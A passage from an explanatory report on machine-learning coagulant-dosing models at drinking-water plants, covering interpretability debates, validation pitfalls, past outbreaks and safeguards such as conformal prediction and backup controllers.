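Carollo, another engineering firm, describes adding the model from the Texas study of 3,000 samples to a digital twin, a running simulation of the plant, to make recommendations in real time. The firm lists less reliance on manual testing as a benefit, but manual jar tests also keep operators in practice.

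### A controller that keeps learning

The systems described so far learn mainly from stored records, whereas a reinforcement-learning system can keep learning while the plant runs. The best-documented work of this kind at a drinking-water plant is the Canadian study *GVFs in the Real World*, by Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023). Their program predicted sensor readings, which the researchers regard as a necessary step towards control, but it did not control anything.

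The program predicts a weighted sum of a sensor's future readings:

o₁ + γo₂ + γ²o₃ + …

Here o₁ is the next reading, o₂ the one after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the tenth reading counts about 39% as much as the first. This weighting makes the target smoother than a single reading at a fixed time ahead, and the researchers found it easier to predict accurately.

The program can learn before all those readings arrive. At each step, it compares its last prediction with the new reading plus γ times its new prediction. Suppose a sensor has held steady at 1.0, so the correct sum is 10. If the next reading is 1.5 and the new prediction is still 10, the comparison value is 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5, so the program raises its estimate slightly towards 10.5.

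A version that kept learning in this way predicted better than one that stopped learning after training on past records. The model has to adapt to a river that runs clear under ice in winter and turns turbid in the spring thaw, and to sensors that gradually get dirty until staff clean them.

The plant's 480 sensors report every second, which gives over 31 million sets of readings a year. But those readings cover at most a few hundred dose changes for a model to learn from, because staff typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day.

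Continual learning also makes it harder to know what operators are trusting, because the program they use in May differs slightly from the one they tested in March. A SHAP chart from March may no longer describe the current program.

RLCore, the commercial successor to this research and the company behind the Drayton Valley agent, does control doses. On 22 June 2026, it announced RLTune, a continually learning program that works alongside the existing controls at water and wastewater plants. Keeping those controls in place could make it easier to return to them if the program performs badly.

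### What are the savings figures worth?

RLCore advertises savings of 15 to 25%, well above most of the figures from individual plants:

| Where | Reported saving | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwaseong | More than 4% of chemical costs | K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* | No comparison period given |
| Hwaseong | 14% of chemical use | Blue Dot Network | No comparison period given |
| Woodland-Davis | 9% of coagulant costs | Diakubama | Model's prediction for five months |
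| Winneke, Melbourne | 8% of alum | Diakubama | Model's prediction for 13 days |
| Plants using RLTune | 15–25% of chemicals and energy | RLCore | Vendor's general claim |

The K-water and certification scheme figures measure different things, because chemical costs depend on prices as well as the amount used. Neither figure separates coagulant from other chemicals. The Jacobs figures are the model's estimates of what the plants could have saved. Plants would achieve those savings only if someone lowered the dose and the water stayed clean.

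Savings also depend on the goal. At Winneke, which supplies about 30% of Melbourne's drinking water, Jacobs also looked at how to remove as much organic matter as possible. This would take 10 to 20% more coagulant, which the model predicted would remove 5 to 10% more organic matter. A plant with this goal might spend more on chemicals even if its model is good.

Even K-water saves only a modest amount of money on chemicals. Shin puts the chemical savings at $1.94 million a year, including disinfectants, out of total savings of $6.79 million. Across 43 plants, the chemical savings average about $45,000 per plant. Blue Dot Network gives almost the same figure for total savings, in Korean won, but calls it a projection.

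### What persuaded the staff?

K-water's experience is the clearest evidence that utilities do not always refuse opaque models. The company accepted one for closed-loop control after early work on dosing and a pilot of about 16 months. But this was the company's decision, and operators may have trusted the system or had little choice. K-water's accounts of the system focus on costs, national policy on digital technology and fewer human errors, and include no interviews with operators or surveys of their opinions.

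More is known about how operators were persuaded in South Australia, where they were free to ignore the model. Braun and colleagues stress that operators need "clear reasons to change" a dose. TRILITY provided these through a long record of past performance and a display of what was happening in the water, neither of which requires an interpretable model. The freedom to refuse, support from the developers and competition between plants probably also helped, but nobody has tested which mattered most.

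The Chinese system's written rules might have reassured staff, but its published results are about coagulant and turbidity, so we can't tell from them whether staff were reassured. At Drayton Valley, operators manage the limits on the dose, which gives them some control over an opaque program, but the published description doesn't include their views either.

### Where are the failures?

None of these accounts of drinking-water plants describes a trial that a utility abandoned, or a bad dose that operators had to correct. Utilities have little reason to publicise a failed trial, and vendors have even less. None of the accounts gives a count of overrides, though a control system could easily log them. Detailed accounts of closed-loop dosing by machine learning are hard to find for Singapore and Japan, although Shin says K-water plans to advise Tokyo's government after requests about its system.

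The Korean government spent more than 60 billion won on pilot projects at 17 "smart" sewage plants, which were meant to reduce spending on electricity and chemicals. After a lawmaker's office requested and obtained the ministry's data, 김 (2026) reported in *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써* in October 2026 that the programme had no performance standards and that five of the plants used more electricity or chemicals during the project.

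## How much does validation prove about a dosing model that nobody can explain?

Utilities that let opaque models set the dose rely on the models' performance. Whether good performance is enough depends on what the tests covered, but it is also partly a question of principle, which philosophers and computer scientists have debated mostly in medicine and criminal justice. Tests on stored data can show that a model works in conditions like those in the data. They show much less about storms, because even a long record contains few of them. A careless choice of test data can also make any model look better than it is.

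### The case for trusting results

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demonstrated reliability can justify using something nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies patients' moods. But plausible theories have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, testing whether something works matters more than explaining why. He warns that a blanket preference for simpler models could be a "lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate.

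London argues that a good score on stored data is not enough, and that regulators should restrict each system to the task it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. London also wants developers to look for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down, and to test the system against current practice before it goes into service. For a dosing model, this could mean permission to set the alum dose at one plant while the river's turbidity is below 100 NTU, after a trial in which the model did at least as well as the operators.

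One of London's examples has a close parallel in water treatment. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. The researchers chose a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the figure for asthma. London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that it would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needed intensive care, which nobody had tested it for.

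At a water plant, settled water may stay clear during storms because operators raise the coagulant dose. A model that leaves out the dose could correctly predict clear water when the river is dirty, and a manager might conclude that storms need no extra coagulant. Anyone reading the model would notice that the dose was missing, and a jar test would also reveal the mistake.

### The case for readable models

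Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin also argues that interpretability need not reduce accuracy, because simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing algorithms did.

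Dosing data fit this description well, since turbidity, colour and pH all have a plain meaning, but the evidence on accuracy is mixed. McKelvey and colleagues found that the opaque model had an advantage of only about 0.02 NTU, while Alansari found a large advantage when testing models on an unfamiliar water.

Rudin also objects to post-hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. This criticism fits LIME's weighted sum better than SHAP, which can mislead for other reasons.

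Rudin also argues that an opaque model is hard to combine with information it lacks. Judges in the United States have used a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it properly. An operator at a treatment plant may learn by telephone that a dam upstream has just released water. If the model is a readable equation, the operator can check whether any input would already reflect the release, rather than risk counting it twice or not at all. A list of an opaque model's inputs would help, but it would not show how strongly the model responds to each one.

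Rudin also points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. This matters less for dosing, because most of the models described so far use fewer than ten measurements. If each of eight sensors were independently faulty 1% of the time, at least one would be faulty about 8% of the time.

Rudin proposes a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the opaque model and predicts that such models would then rarely qualify. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would take a dosing vendor little work and would show a utility how much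 accuracy it gains by accepting opacity. The stronger rule would also require someone to decide whether a difference as small as 0.02 NTU means that two models perform unequally.

### Is reliability a good enough reason to act?

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that staff can justifiably trust a dose calculated by a hypothetical opaque chemotherapy program if the program reliably gives good doses. They describe four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can check the program's results against known solutions and experiments, test whether the results depend on questionable assumptions, review its earlier successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it. A coagulation model could have all four kinds of evidence even if nobody could follow its calculation.

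They also argue that explaining an opaque program with a second program only moves the problem, because people then need a reason to trust the second one. Rudin would largely agree. This objection doesn't apply to a readable dosing equation, because the equation is the model itself.

Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting a result does not settle what to do about it. If a reliable program detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor might give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Dosing involves a similar judgement. If a model's best estimate is 30 mg/L, someone still has to decide whether to add 3 mg/L as a margin against underdosing. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of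 Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the "lethal prejudice" charge by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones, and that extra accuracy helps nobody if staff ignore the system. Designers therefore have a practical reason to provide interpretable systems. This argument is stronger in advisory mode than in closed-loop control, where the dose changes whether or not the operator likes the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations can improve users' understanding and the accuracy of clinicians working with AI, even if they only approximate the model. The large review by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit of that kind on average.

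### Is coagulation more like medicine or bridge-building?

London's argument is about fields where people understand causes poorly. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts can calculate how a bridge will carry a load and explain each decision. Coagulation falls between the two. A chemist can calculate how much alkalinity a dose of alum will use up, but nobody calculates the best dose for a river from first principles. Plants find it with jar tests, and even the chemical formulas described earlier contain constants that researchers fitted to data.

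London's argument therefore supports using an opaque model to predict the dose more strongly than it supports using a model that ignores alkalinity. Where the chemistry is known, a developer has no good reason to make the model learn it from records, or to leave operators unable to check whether the model has learned it.

Coagulation is also easier to test than a medical treatment. An operator can try six doses on samples of the same water in about an hour without exposing anyone to a bad one, whereas a doctor cannot give one patient six treatments and keep the best. It is therefore more reasonable to demand good evidence that a dosing model performs well, and the demand should be strict because a single bad dose can affect everyone who drinks the water.

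### What does a test score measure?

A developer validates a model by running it on records it was not trained on and comparing its output with known values. The turbidity of the settled water is a more useful value to compare than the operators' past doses, because agreement with those doses is weak evidence about the water.

Plant records show only what happened at the dose the plant used. Suppose the plant added 30 mg/L one afternoon and the settled water measured 1.2 NTU. The model correctly predicts 1.2 NTU at 30 mg/L, but it also predicts 1.3 NTU at 24 mg/L and recommends the lower dose because it costs less. The plant has no record of that afternoon's water at 24 mg/L, so validation against the records can't test the prediction behind the recommendation. Checking that prediction requires trying the lower dose in a jar or in the plant.

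An average score can also hide large errors in the hours that matter most. Suppose a model's error is 2% in 8,640 calm hours and 40% in 120 storm hours. Its average error over the year is only 2.5%. Scoring the storm hours separately would reveal the problem.

*Machine learning paradigms in natural and engineered water systems* (2026), a review, concludes that many studies in the field remain proofs of concept. Their models learn from sparse data and rarely connect to operating decisions. A good test score from such a study shows the method is promising, but a plant would still have to run its own tests.

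### Why neighbouring hours give the answer away

Developers usually set aside about a fifth of their records for testing, either a random sample or the most recent ones. With hourly data, this choice can change the test result substantially.

In the Chaudière River study, Ortiz-Lopez and colleagues trained models to predict the turbidity of the raw water, not a dose. They randomly split more than 4,000 hourly records from one season, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. On the test records, the tree ensembles had an R² of 0.98 or 0.99.

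A random split scatters test hours among training hours. If 20% of hours are held out for testing, a typical test hour has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that the hour before or the hour after is in the training data, and a 64% chance that both are. Suppose the river is at 88 NTU at 3 p.m. and 92 NTU at 5 p.m., and both hours are in the training data. The model can then predict about 90 NTU for 4 p.m. because that hour's river flow and upstream turbidity almost match those two records. It can't forecast tomorrow this way, because nobody has measured the surrounding hours yet.

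The problem is clearest with storms. In a storm lasting 48 hours, about 38 hours go into training and 10 into testing. The test then measures how well the model fills in the missing hours of a storm it was trained on, but an operator wants to know how it will handle the next storm.

The Quebec results hint at the size of this effect. At the intake furthest downstream, the tree ensemble had a typical test error of 1.33 NTU, compared with 8.49 NTU for a linear equation. A linear equation has too few coefficients to memorise individual hours, so it gains little from the leak. The ensemble's advantage probably comes partly from memorisation and partly from a real ability to represent curved relationships. The leak cannot explain all of the ensemble's accuracy, because its R² fell to 0.75 under the same random split when the researchers removed both upstream turbidity readings.

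Filling in missing readings may have added to the leak. About 10.5% of the turbidity readings were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with a smoothing method that uses readings from before and after each gap. If any filled values ended up in the test set, the model was partly predicting a smooth curve drawn through its own training data. Ortiz-Lopez and colleagues advise against basing critical decisions on the models alone, and suggest that future work could test on blocks of time.

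*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage* (2026), a Sri Lankan study, used 7,975 hourly records from the Ambathale plant in 2024. It kept them in chronological order, training on the first 80% and testing on the last 20%, or roughly the last ten weeks of the year. The best model, a random forest, predicted the turbidity of settled water with an R² of 0.79 and a typical error of 0.52. Those figures imply that always guessing the average would have given a typical error of about 1.14, more than twice as large. The study suggests using the model to simulate several alum doses and choosing the one with the lowest predicted turbidity. Its test doesn't cover choosing doses this way, for the reason given above.

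The two studies predict different things at different places, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.79 does not measure the effect of the split. Zhang and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they tried both kinds of split on the same data from the Texas plant. Random splits gave higher accuracy than time-based splits, which are closer to real forecasting.

A split by date may not test the model on a difficult storm, because the last ten weeks of a year may be calm or contain only one easy storm. A developer with several years of records could instead leave out one whole storm at a time, along with a few days on either side, train the model on everything else and test it on the missing storm. This would give a separate score for each storm, which is close to what a plant manager wants to know.

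### What happens when the water is unfamiliar?

Testing a dosing model on past data indicates how it will perform only if future conditions resemble past ones. A wildfire upstream, a new coagulant or a replacement sensor can cause a mismatch, which statisticians call distribution shift.

Zhang and colleagues used an input similarity score, which compares incoming data with the training conditions, to measure how much a model's performance depends on that similarity. The best method varied with the score, so they built a combined model that uses it to choose among a random forest, a linear method and a neural network.

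Models that agree on ordinary water can diverge on unusual water. Suppose the dirtiest water in the records was at 80 NTU and received 45 mg/L. Each tree in a random forest can return only averages of the doses it was trained on, so at 300 NTU the forest still recommends about 45 mg/L. A linear equation that adds 0.3 mg/L for each additional NTU recommends 111 mg/L. Either dose could be badly wrong, and the two models could still have scored identically on every day in the records. An engineer can calculate the linear equation's answer for 300 NTU on paper. Entering 300 into the forest would expose a bad recommendation just as well, if someone thought to try it.

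Alansari's network failed in this way on very turbid water, and opaque models in other fields have failed similarly. Rudin describes how an air-quality model that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong. Rudin also cites a medical network that used the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the X-ray machine rather than the patient. The network could do well at the hospital that supplied the images but badly at one with different equipment.

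A similarity score covers only what the plant measures. If alkalinity is not among the inputs, the water may still score as highly similar to past data after a storm halves its alkalinity.

### What do twelve good storms prove?

Suppose a plant runs a model for a year, and it handles all 12 storms and thousands of calm hours without a bad dose. If the model fails in a share p of storms, the chance that it gets through 12 in a row is

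(1 − p)¹²

A model that fails in one storm out of ten has a 28% chance of a perfect year (0.9¹²), so a perfect year is weak evidence against a failure rate of 10%. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The record therefore cannot rule out a failure rate as high as about 22% of storms, or two to three storms a year, though the real rate may be far lower. The thousands of calm hours do not reduce this upper limit, because they only show how the model performs in calm water.

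More storms help slowly:

| Storms handled without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At 12 storms a year, it would take about five years to bring the limit down to 5% and 25 years to reach 1%. Retraining the model may restart the count. A single failure in the first 12 storms would raise the limit to about 34%. Ortiz-Lopez and colleagues identified four extreme turbidity events in their season, so even success on all four would leave the limit at 53%.

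The calculation assumes that storms are independent and similar, which is often untrue of real storms. If the 12 storms came in four wet spells, and the river behaved similarly throughout each spell, they might provide little more evidence than four independent tests. If the next storm is twice as large as any of the 12, or falls on melting snow, the 22% limit does not apply, and the true risk could be much higher.

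The plant can learn more from the same storms by recording how close the settled water came to its turbidity limit in each one. With a limit of 2 NTU, 12 storms in which the water stayed at or below 1 NTU are more reassuring than 12 in which it reached 1.9. Old records and jar tests on artificially muddied water can add trials, although neither fully reproduces a real flood.

The same arithmetic applies to a readable equation and to a newly hired operator, but people have other evidence about those two. An engineer can read the equation and see that it leaves out alkalinity, and an interviewer can ask the operator what to do when alkalinity runs out. The best argument for interpretability in dosing is that reading a model takes the same effort however rare the storm is. But reading helps only with faults that someone recognises, and the experiment with apartment prices showed that people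 can overlook a strange result even with the coefficients in front of them.

### Milwaukee, 1993

Two outbreaks of *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that chlorine does not control effectively, show what can happen when coagulation fails in unusual conditions. Neither involved machine learning, and because both went badly wrong, they can't show how often a better explanation or a better test would help. They still allow a comparison of explanations and tests in real events.

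Milwaukee takes its water from Lake Michigan through two plants, both of which used the coagulant polyaluminium chloride in 1993. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* dates a failure at one of them to about 23 March. Haycock (2025), in *How the outbreak of disease changed the way we engineer water*, reports that the turbidity of treated water from the southern plant reached 1.7 NTU on 28 and 30 March, although staff had adjusted the coagulant dose. The plant shut down on 9 April, and by 20 April cases of diarrhoea were back to their usual level. Marsh (2023), in *Public Water Supply Contamination*, reports that about 403,000 people fell ill and 69 died. Corso, Kramer and colleagues (2003), in *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak*, put the cost of the illness at $96.2 million.

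The main investigation was by Mac Kenzie and colleagues (1994), in *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection*. Haycock reports that they found no obvious mechanical breakdown in the flocculators or filters. But a streaming-current monitor was not in use because it had been installed incorrectly, and the instruments for continuously measuring filtered turbidity were not running either. Difficulty finding the right dose of polyaluminium chloride was one contributing factor.

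If an opaque model had been setting the dose, a SHAP chart would have shown which lake measurements had raised or lowered it, but staff needed to know that the dose was not working. A readable model of how the coagulant behaves might have suggested a better dose. But the investigators called the treated water's turbidity in those weeks "unprecedented", so a model fitted to the plant's history would have had no similar data to learn from.

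An alarm would probably have helped more. After the outbreak, the utility installed a continuous turbidity monitor on each filter, with an automatic shutdown above 0.3 NTU. The reading on 28 March, 12 days before the plant closed, was more than five times that level. The same shutdown in 1993 would have stopped much of the contaminated water, regardless of how the dose was chosen.

It might not have prevented the whole outbreak. More people than expected had fallen ill before 23 March, which suggests that parasites were already getting through while the water still looked normal. Mac Kenzie and colleagues also mention an English outbreak in which treated water stayed below 0.5 NTU. Milwaukee's water met the legal limits of the time, and the City of Milwaukee notes that there was then no established method of testing water for the parasite. A dosing model validated against the 1993 turbidity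 limits could have passed and still let the parasite through. The value of validation depends on the measure of success, and turbidity is an imperfect measure for a rare contaminant.

### North Battleford, 2001

The second outbreak was in North Battleford, a small city in Saskatchewan that drew its water from a river a few kilometres downstream of its own sewage works. The Western Producer's *Sask. to hold inquiry into bad water* dates the start of the problem to maintenance on the treatment system on 20 March 2001. Jameson, Hung and colleagues explain in *Cryptosporidium Outbreak (Water Treatment Failure)* that the settling tank did not remove enough solids, and particles broke through the filters.

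According to the Safe Drinking Water Foundation, an educational charity, an employee began sending water to the city's supply tank when the water's turbidity was 2.29 NTU. Solids were not settling. Staff tried different chemical doses, washed the filters more often and later added a clay called bentonite, but settling did not resume until 24 April. In that time, turbidity was above 0.3 NTU for 13 days and above 0.5 NTU for nine.

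The city first told residents to boil their water on 25 April, 36 days after the maintenance. According to SaskToday, Health Canada estimated that between 5,800 and 7,100 people from the area fell ill, along with hundreds of visitors. Jameson and colleagues put the number in hospital at about 50.

An explanation of the dose would have been even less useful here than in Milwaukee. The staff chose the doses themselves, so nothing about them was hidden, and changing them did not help. The problem was the state of the tank. A model that used only river measurements would probably have recommended its usual dose for that water. Its explanation and an input similarity score would both have looked normal, because neither would have reflected the tank's condition.

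Someone who understood the treatment process could have recognised that sending out water at 2.29 NTU was dangerous, with or without a model. A simple comparison of expected and measured turbidity after the settling tank would also have exposed the failure within hours. Ordinary validation might well have missed it, because a plant restarts its settling tank after maintenance far less often than storms occur. A year of test data could include thousands of hours of river measurements but no restarts.

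## What can keep the water safe when an opaque model sets the dose?

A plant can use protections that work even when no one can explain an opaque model's dose, such as the turbidity comparison that would have exposed the failure at North Battleford. Some check the readings before the model uses them, some limit the dose, and others monitor the treated water. They can stop many bad doses, but a plausible dose that is wrong for the current water can pass most of them. Water regulators have written about alarms, manual control and shutdown. The more technical methods come from statistics and aerospace engineering, so their relevance to coagulant dosing is largely inferred.

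### Are the readings real, and did the pump deliver?

Before each run, the control system can check that every reading is physically possible and has not changed faster than the river could. A value that stays exactly the same for an hour suggests a dead sensor. A plant with two turbidity meters can also require them to agree within, say, 20%. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes similar checks in aircraft software for missing signals from components and data outside a reasonable range.

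Two meters on the same sample line can foul together and still agree, so it helps to compare different kinds of measurement. If turbidity climbs while river flow and conductivity stay level, someone should go and look at the water.

The plant must also check that the pump delivers the dose the model recommends, because even a perfect model can't prevent faults in the pumps or the shutdown system. DWQR, Scotland's drinking-water regulator, assessed an incident at the Manse Street treatment works in July 2020. The colour of the raw water had risen from 50 to 80 Hazen units in a day, and after jar tests the operator raised the coagulant dose from 3.08 mg/L to between 4.5 and 5 mg/L. Both the duty pump and the standby pump tripped at the higher setting, so the operator returned to the old dose. During the same incident, the plant was still running even though the coagulant flow meter read below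 the level that should have triggered a shutdown.

The Wisconsin Administrative Code lists chemical feeder failure among the alarms for unattended plants. The Great Lakes–Upper Mississippi River Board says that some critical functions may need a second alarm.

### Has the model seen water like this before?

Accurate readings can still describe water unlike anything in the training data. Limits on each reading miss unusual combinations, as the researchers at Sweden's Görväln plant acknowledged. The Mahalanobis distance takes combinations into account. It measures how far today's water is from the average of the training records, allowing for how much each measurement varies and which ones usually move together. For two measurements, the formula is

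D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

z₁ and z₂ are today's readings, expressed in standard deviations above or below their averages, and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. With more than two measurements, the calculation uses a table of all their correlations.

In an invented example, a river's turbidity averages 12 NTU with a standard deviation of 12 NTU, and its conductivity averages 300 microsiemens per centimetre (µS/cm) with a standard deviation of 50 µS/cm. Rain muddies the water and dilutes its dissolved salts, so the two measurements are negatively correlated, with a coefficient of −0.7.

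| Turbidity | Conductivity | z₁ | z₂ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 NTU | 240 µS/cm | 1.5 | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| 30 NTU | 360 µS/cm | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

No single reading in the table is extreme, but muddy water with extra salt is rare on this river. These readings together could come from road salt, an industrial discharge or a faulty meter.

Distance from the average works badly when the training records form separate clusters, such as clear winter water and muddy summer water. Water halfway between them would be close to the average even if the plant had never treated any like it. Measuring the distance to the few most similar training records avoids this problem.

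Someone still has to choose the distance that triggers an alarm. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that works with any such score. The developer calculates the distance for ordinary records that were not used to fit the averages, then sorts the results. With 999 records and an accepted false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest distance. If new ordinary water comes from the same distribution, no more than 1% of it should exceed that threshold. A plant that checks every hour could still get about 88 false alarms a year, probably in clusters because neighbouring hours are alike.

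The 1% figure covers false alarms only and does not guarantee that the test will flag a dangerous storm.

### How wrong could the recommendation be?

A model also makes errors on water similar to that in its training data. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction, and it works with any model, including an opaque one.

Suppose a model predicts the dose that would work best in a jar test, and the plant has kept back 99 jar tests that the developers did not use for training. For each test, the developers record the size of the model's error, ignoring its sign, and then they sort the errors. For a 90% interval they take the error with the rank

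⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of tests, α is the accepted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th smallest error is 4 mg/L, a recommendation of 25 mg/L gets an interval from 21 to 29 mg/L.

The guarantee assumes that tomorrow's jar test is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that the order of the 100 tests has no bearing on their errors. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model and any distribution of errors.

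However, the 90% is an average over all kinds of water. If storms make up 5% of the tests, an interval that is right for 94% of calm tests and only 10% of storm tests is still right about 90% of the time.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a remedy, calibrating each group separately, but it requires enough storm tests. With 12 storm tests, the rank for a 90% interval is ⌈13 × 0.9⌉ = 12, so the interval must cover the largest error among them. If that error was 15 mg/L, a recommendation of 45 mg/L would have an interval from 30 to 60 mg/L, which is useful mainly as a reason to call the operator. With fewer than nine tests, the method cannot give a finite 90% interval.

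Changing water weakens the guarantee because old errors stop being representative of new ones. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) defines the loss as the coverage gap and shows how large it can be. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates give, the chance that the interval contains the right answer is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢεᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight given to old test i, and εᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution behind that test differs from today's. With 99 equally weighted tests, each weight is 0.01. If every ε is 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 80%. If every ε is 0.5, the formula guarantees nothing. The interval may do much better than this lower bound, but nobody can measure ε while a storm is arriving.

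Both works suggest giving recent data more weight, for example by reducing the weight by 1% for each step back in time. This suits gradual changes, such as a new season, but could make things worse before a storm. With hourly data, a record from two weeks ago would count only about 3% as much as the latest one. After two dry weeks, the interval would therefore be based almost entirely on calm water and would probably be too narrow when the rain came.

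*Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) applies conformal prediction to customers' water demand, arguing that the forecasting model removes the seasonal pattern and leaves roughly exchangeable errors. This would be harder to argue for dosing, because a model's errors probably grow as the river gets dirtier. Tests on dosing data are scarce. The Sri Lankan study, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Settled Water Turbidity for Optimizing Alum Dosage*, lists conformal prediction as a keyword, but its abstract reports no intervals.

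The calibration records should be jar-test results. With operators' past doses, a 90% interval would show only what operators would probably have done.

### Limits on the dose

The control system can keep the dose between a minimum and a maximum, whatever the model recommends. It can also limit how fast the dose changes, so that one bad prediction cannot move it far before anyone notices.

A rate limit can itself cause an underdose. With a limit of 5 mg/L per hour, raising the dose from 20 to 40 mg/L takes four hours, and a river can change much faster. Since underdosing is the more serious error, a plant could restrict decreases more tightly than increases and let operators exceed the limit.

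Fixed limits also have to allow every dose the river sometimes needs. If the river needs 20 mg/L in a dry May and 55 mg/L in a November flood, the limits must permit 25 mg/L on a day that needs 40. The plant could instead keep the model within a narrow band around its existing dose table. This would prevent larger errors but also stop the model from improving much on the table.

### A simple controller in reserve

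Run-time assurance goes further than a limit because it can take control away from the model. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g, sending the jet into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up. The system could do this without any information about why the jet was diving, and the same principle works when the main controller is a neural network.

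The best-known design, Simplex, has a primary controller for normal work and a backup controller that is simple enough to verify thoroughly. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch selects which controller's output to use. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes Simplex as a design for process-control systems, although most published applications are in aircraft and other vehicles. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a related arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

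At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next action would lead to. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over. The monitor has to predict because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that has not hit a wall but is two feet from it and moving at 100 miles an hour.

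A settling tank can be in the same position, with the water leaving it at 1 NTU while the tank holds two hours' worth of water that received too little coagulant. Ideally, the monitor would predict how the water now entering the plant will settle, but this requires a reliable model of coagulation. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can calculate an aircraft's path far better than the best coagulant dose for river water, so run-time assurance at a water plant would be a sensible precaution, but it would not provide the mathematical guarantee.

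For coagulation, the backup could be a table of doses from the plant's own jar tests, with a generous margin. The backup should not share the model's weaknesses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that several learned components share, and recommends combining different methods or sensors. If the network and the table both ignore organic matter, both can give the wrong dose at the same time. The backup also needs rules for other equipment. A jump to 42 mg/L of alum would consume 21 mg/L of alkalinity, so on a poorly buffered river the lime feed would have to start at the same time.

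The plant must also decide when the model gets control back. In an unlatched design, control returns as soon as the warning condition clears. With delays of two hours or more, this could make the dose swing repeatedly between the two controllers' settings. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition is met, such as three hours of clear settled water and an operator's confirmation.

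False alarms are a serious problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Operators might well do the same with a backup that doubled the coagulant dose every few weeks for no reason.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could meet the requirements alone. If the dose table does nearly as well as the network, the plant should use the table alone. Combining the two makes sense when the table is safe but wastes coagulant, and the network saves enough of it on ordinary days to justify the extra equipment and testing.

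### Approval, shutdown and diversion

A plant can require an operator's approval for large dose changes. If nobody answers, the backup's dose is a better default than the old dose, which would be too low in a storm. Operators may also approve a bad dose because of automation bias.

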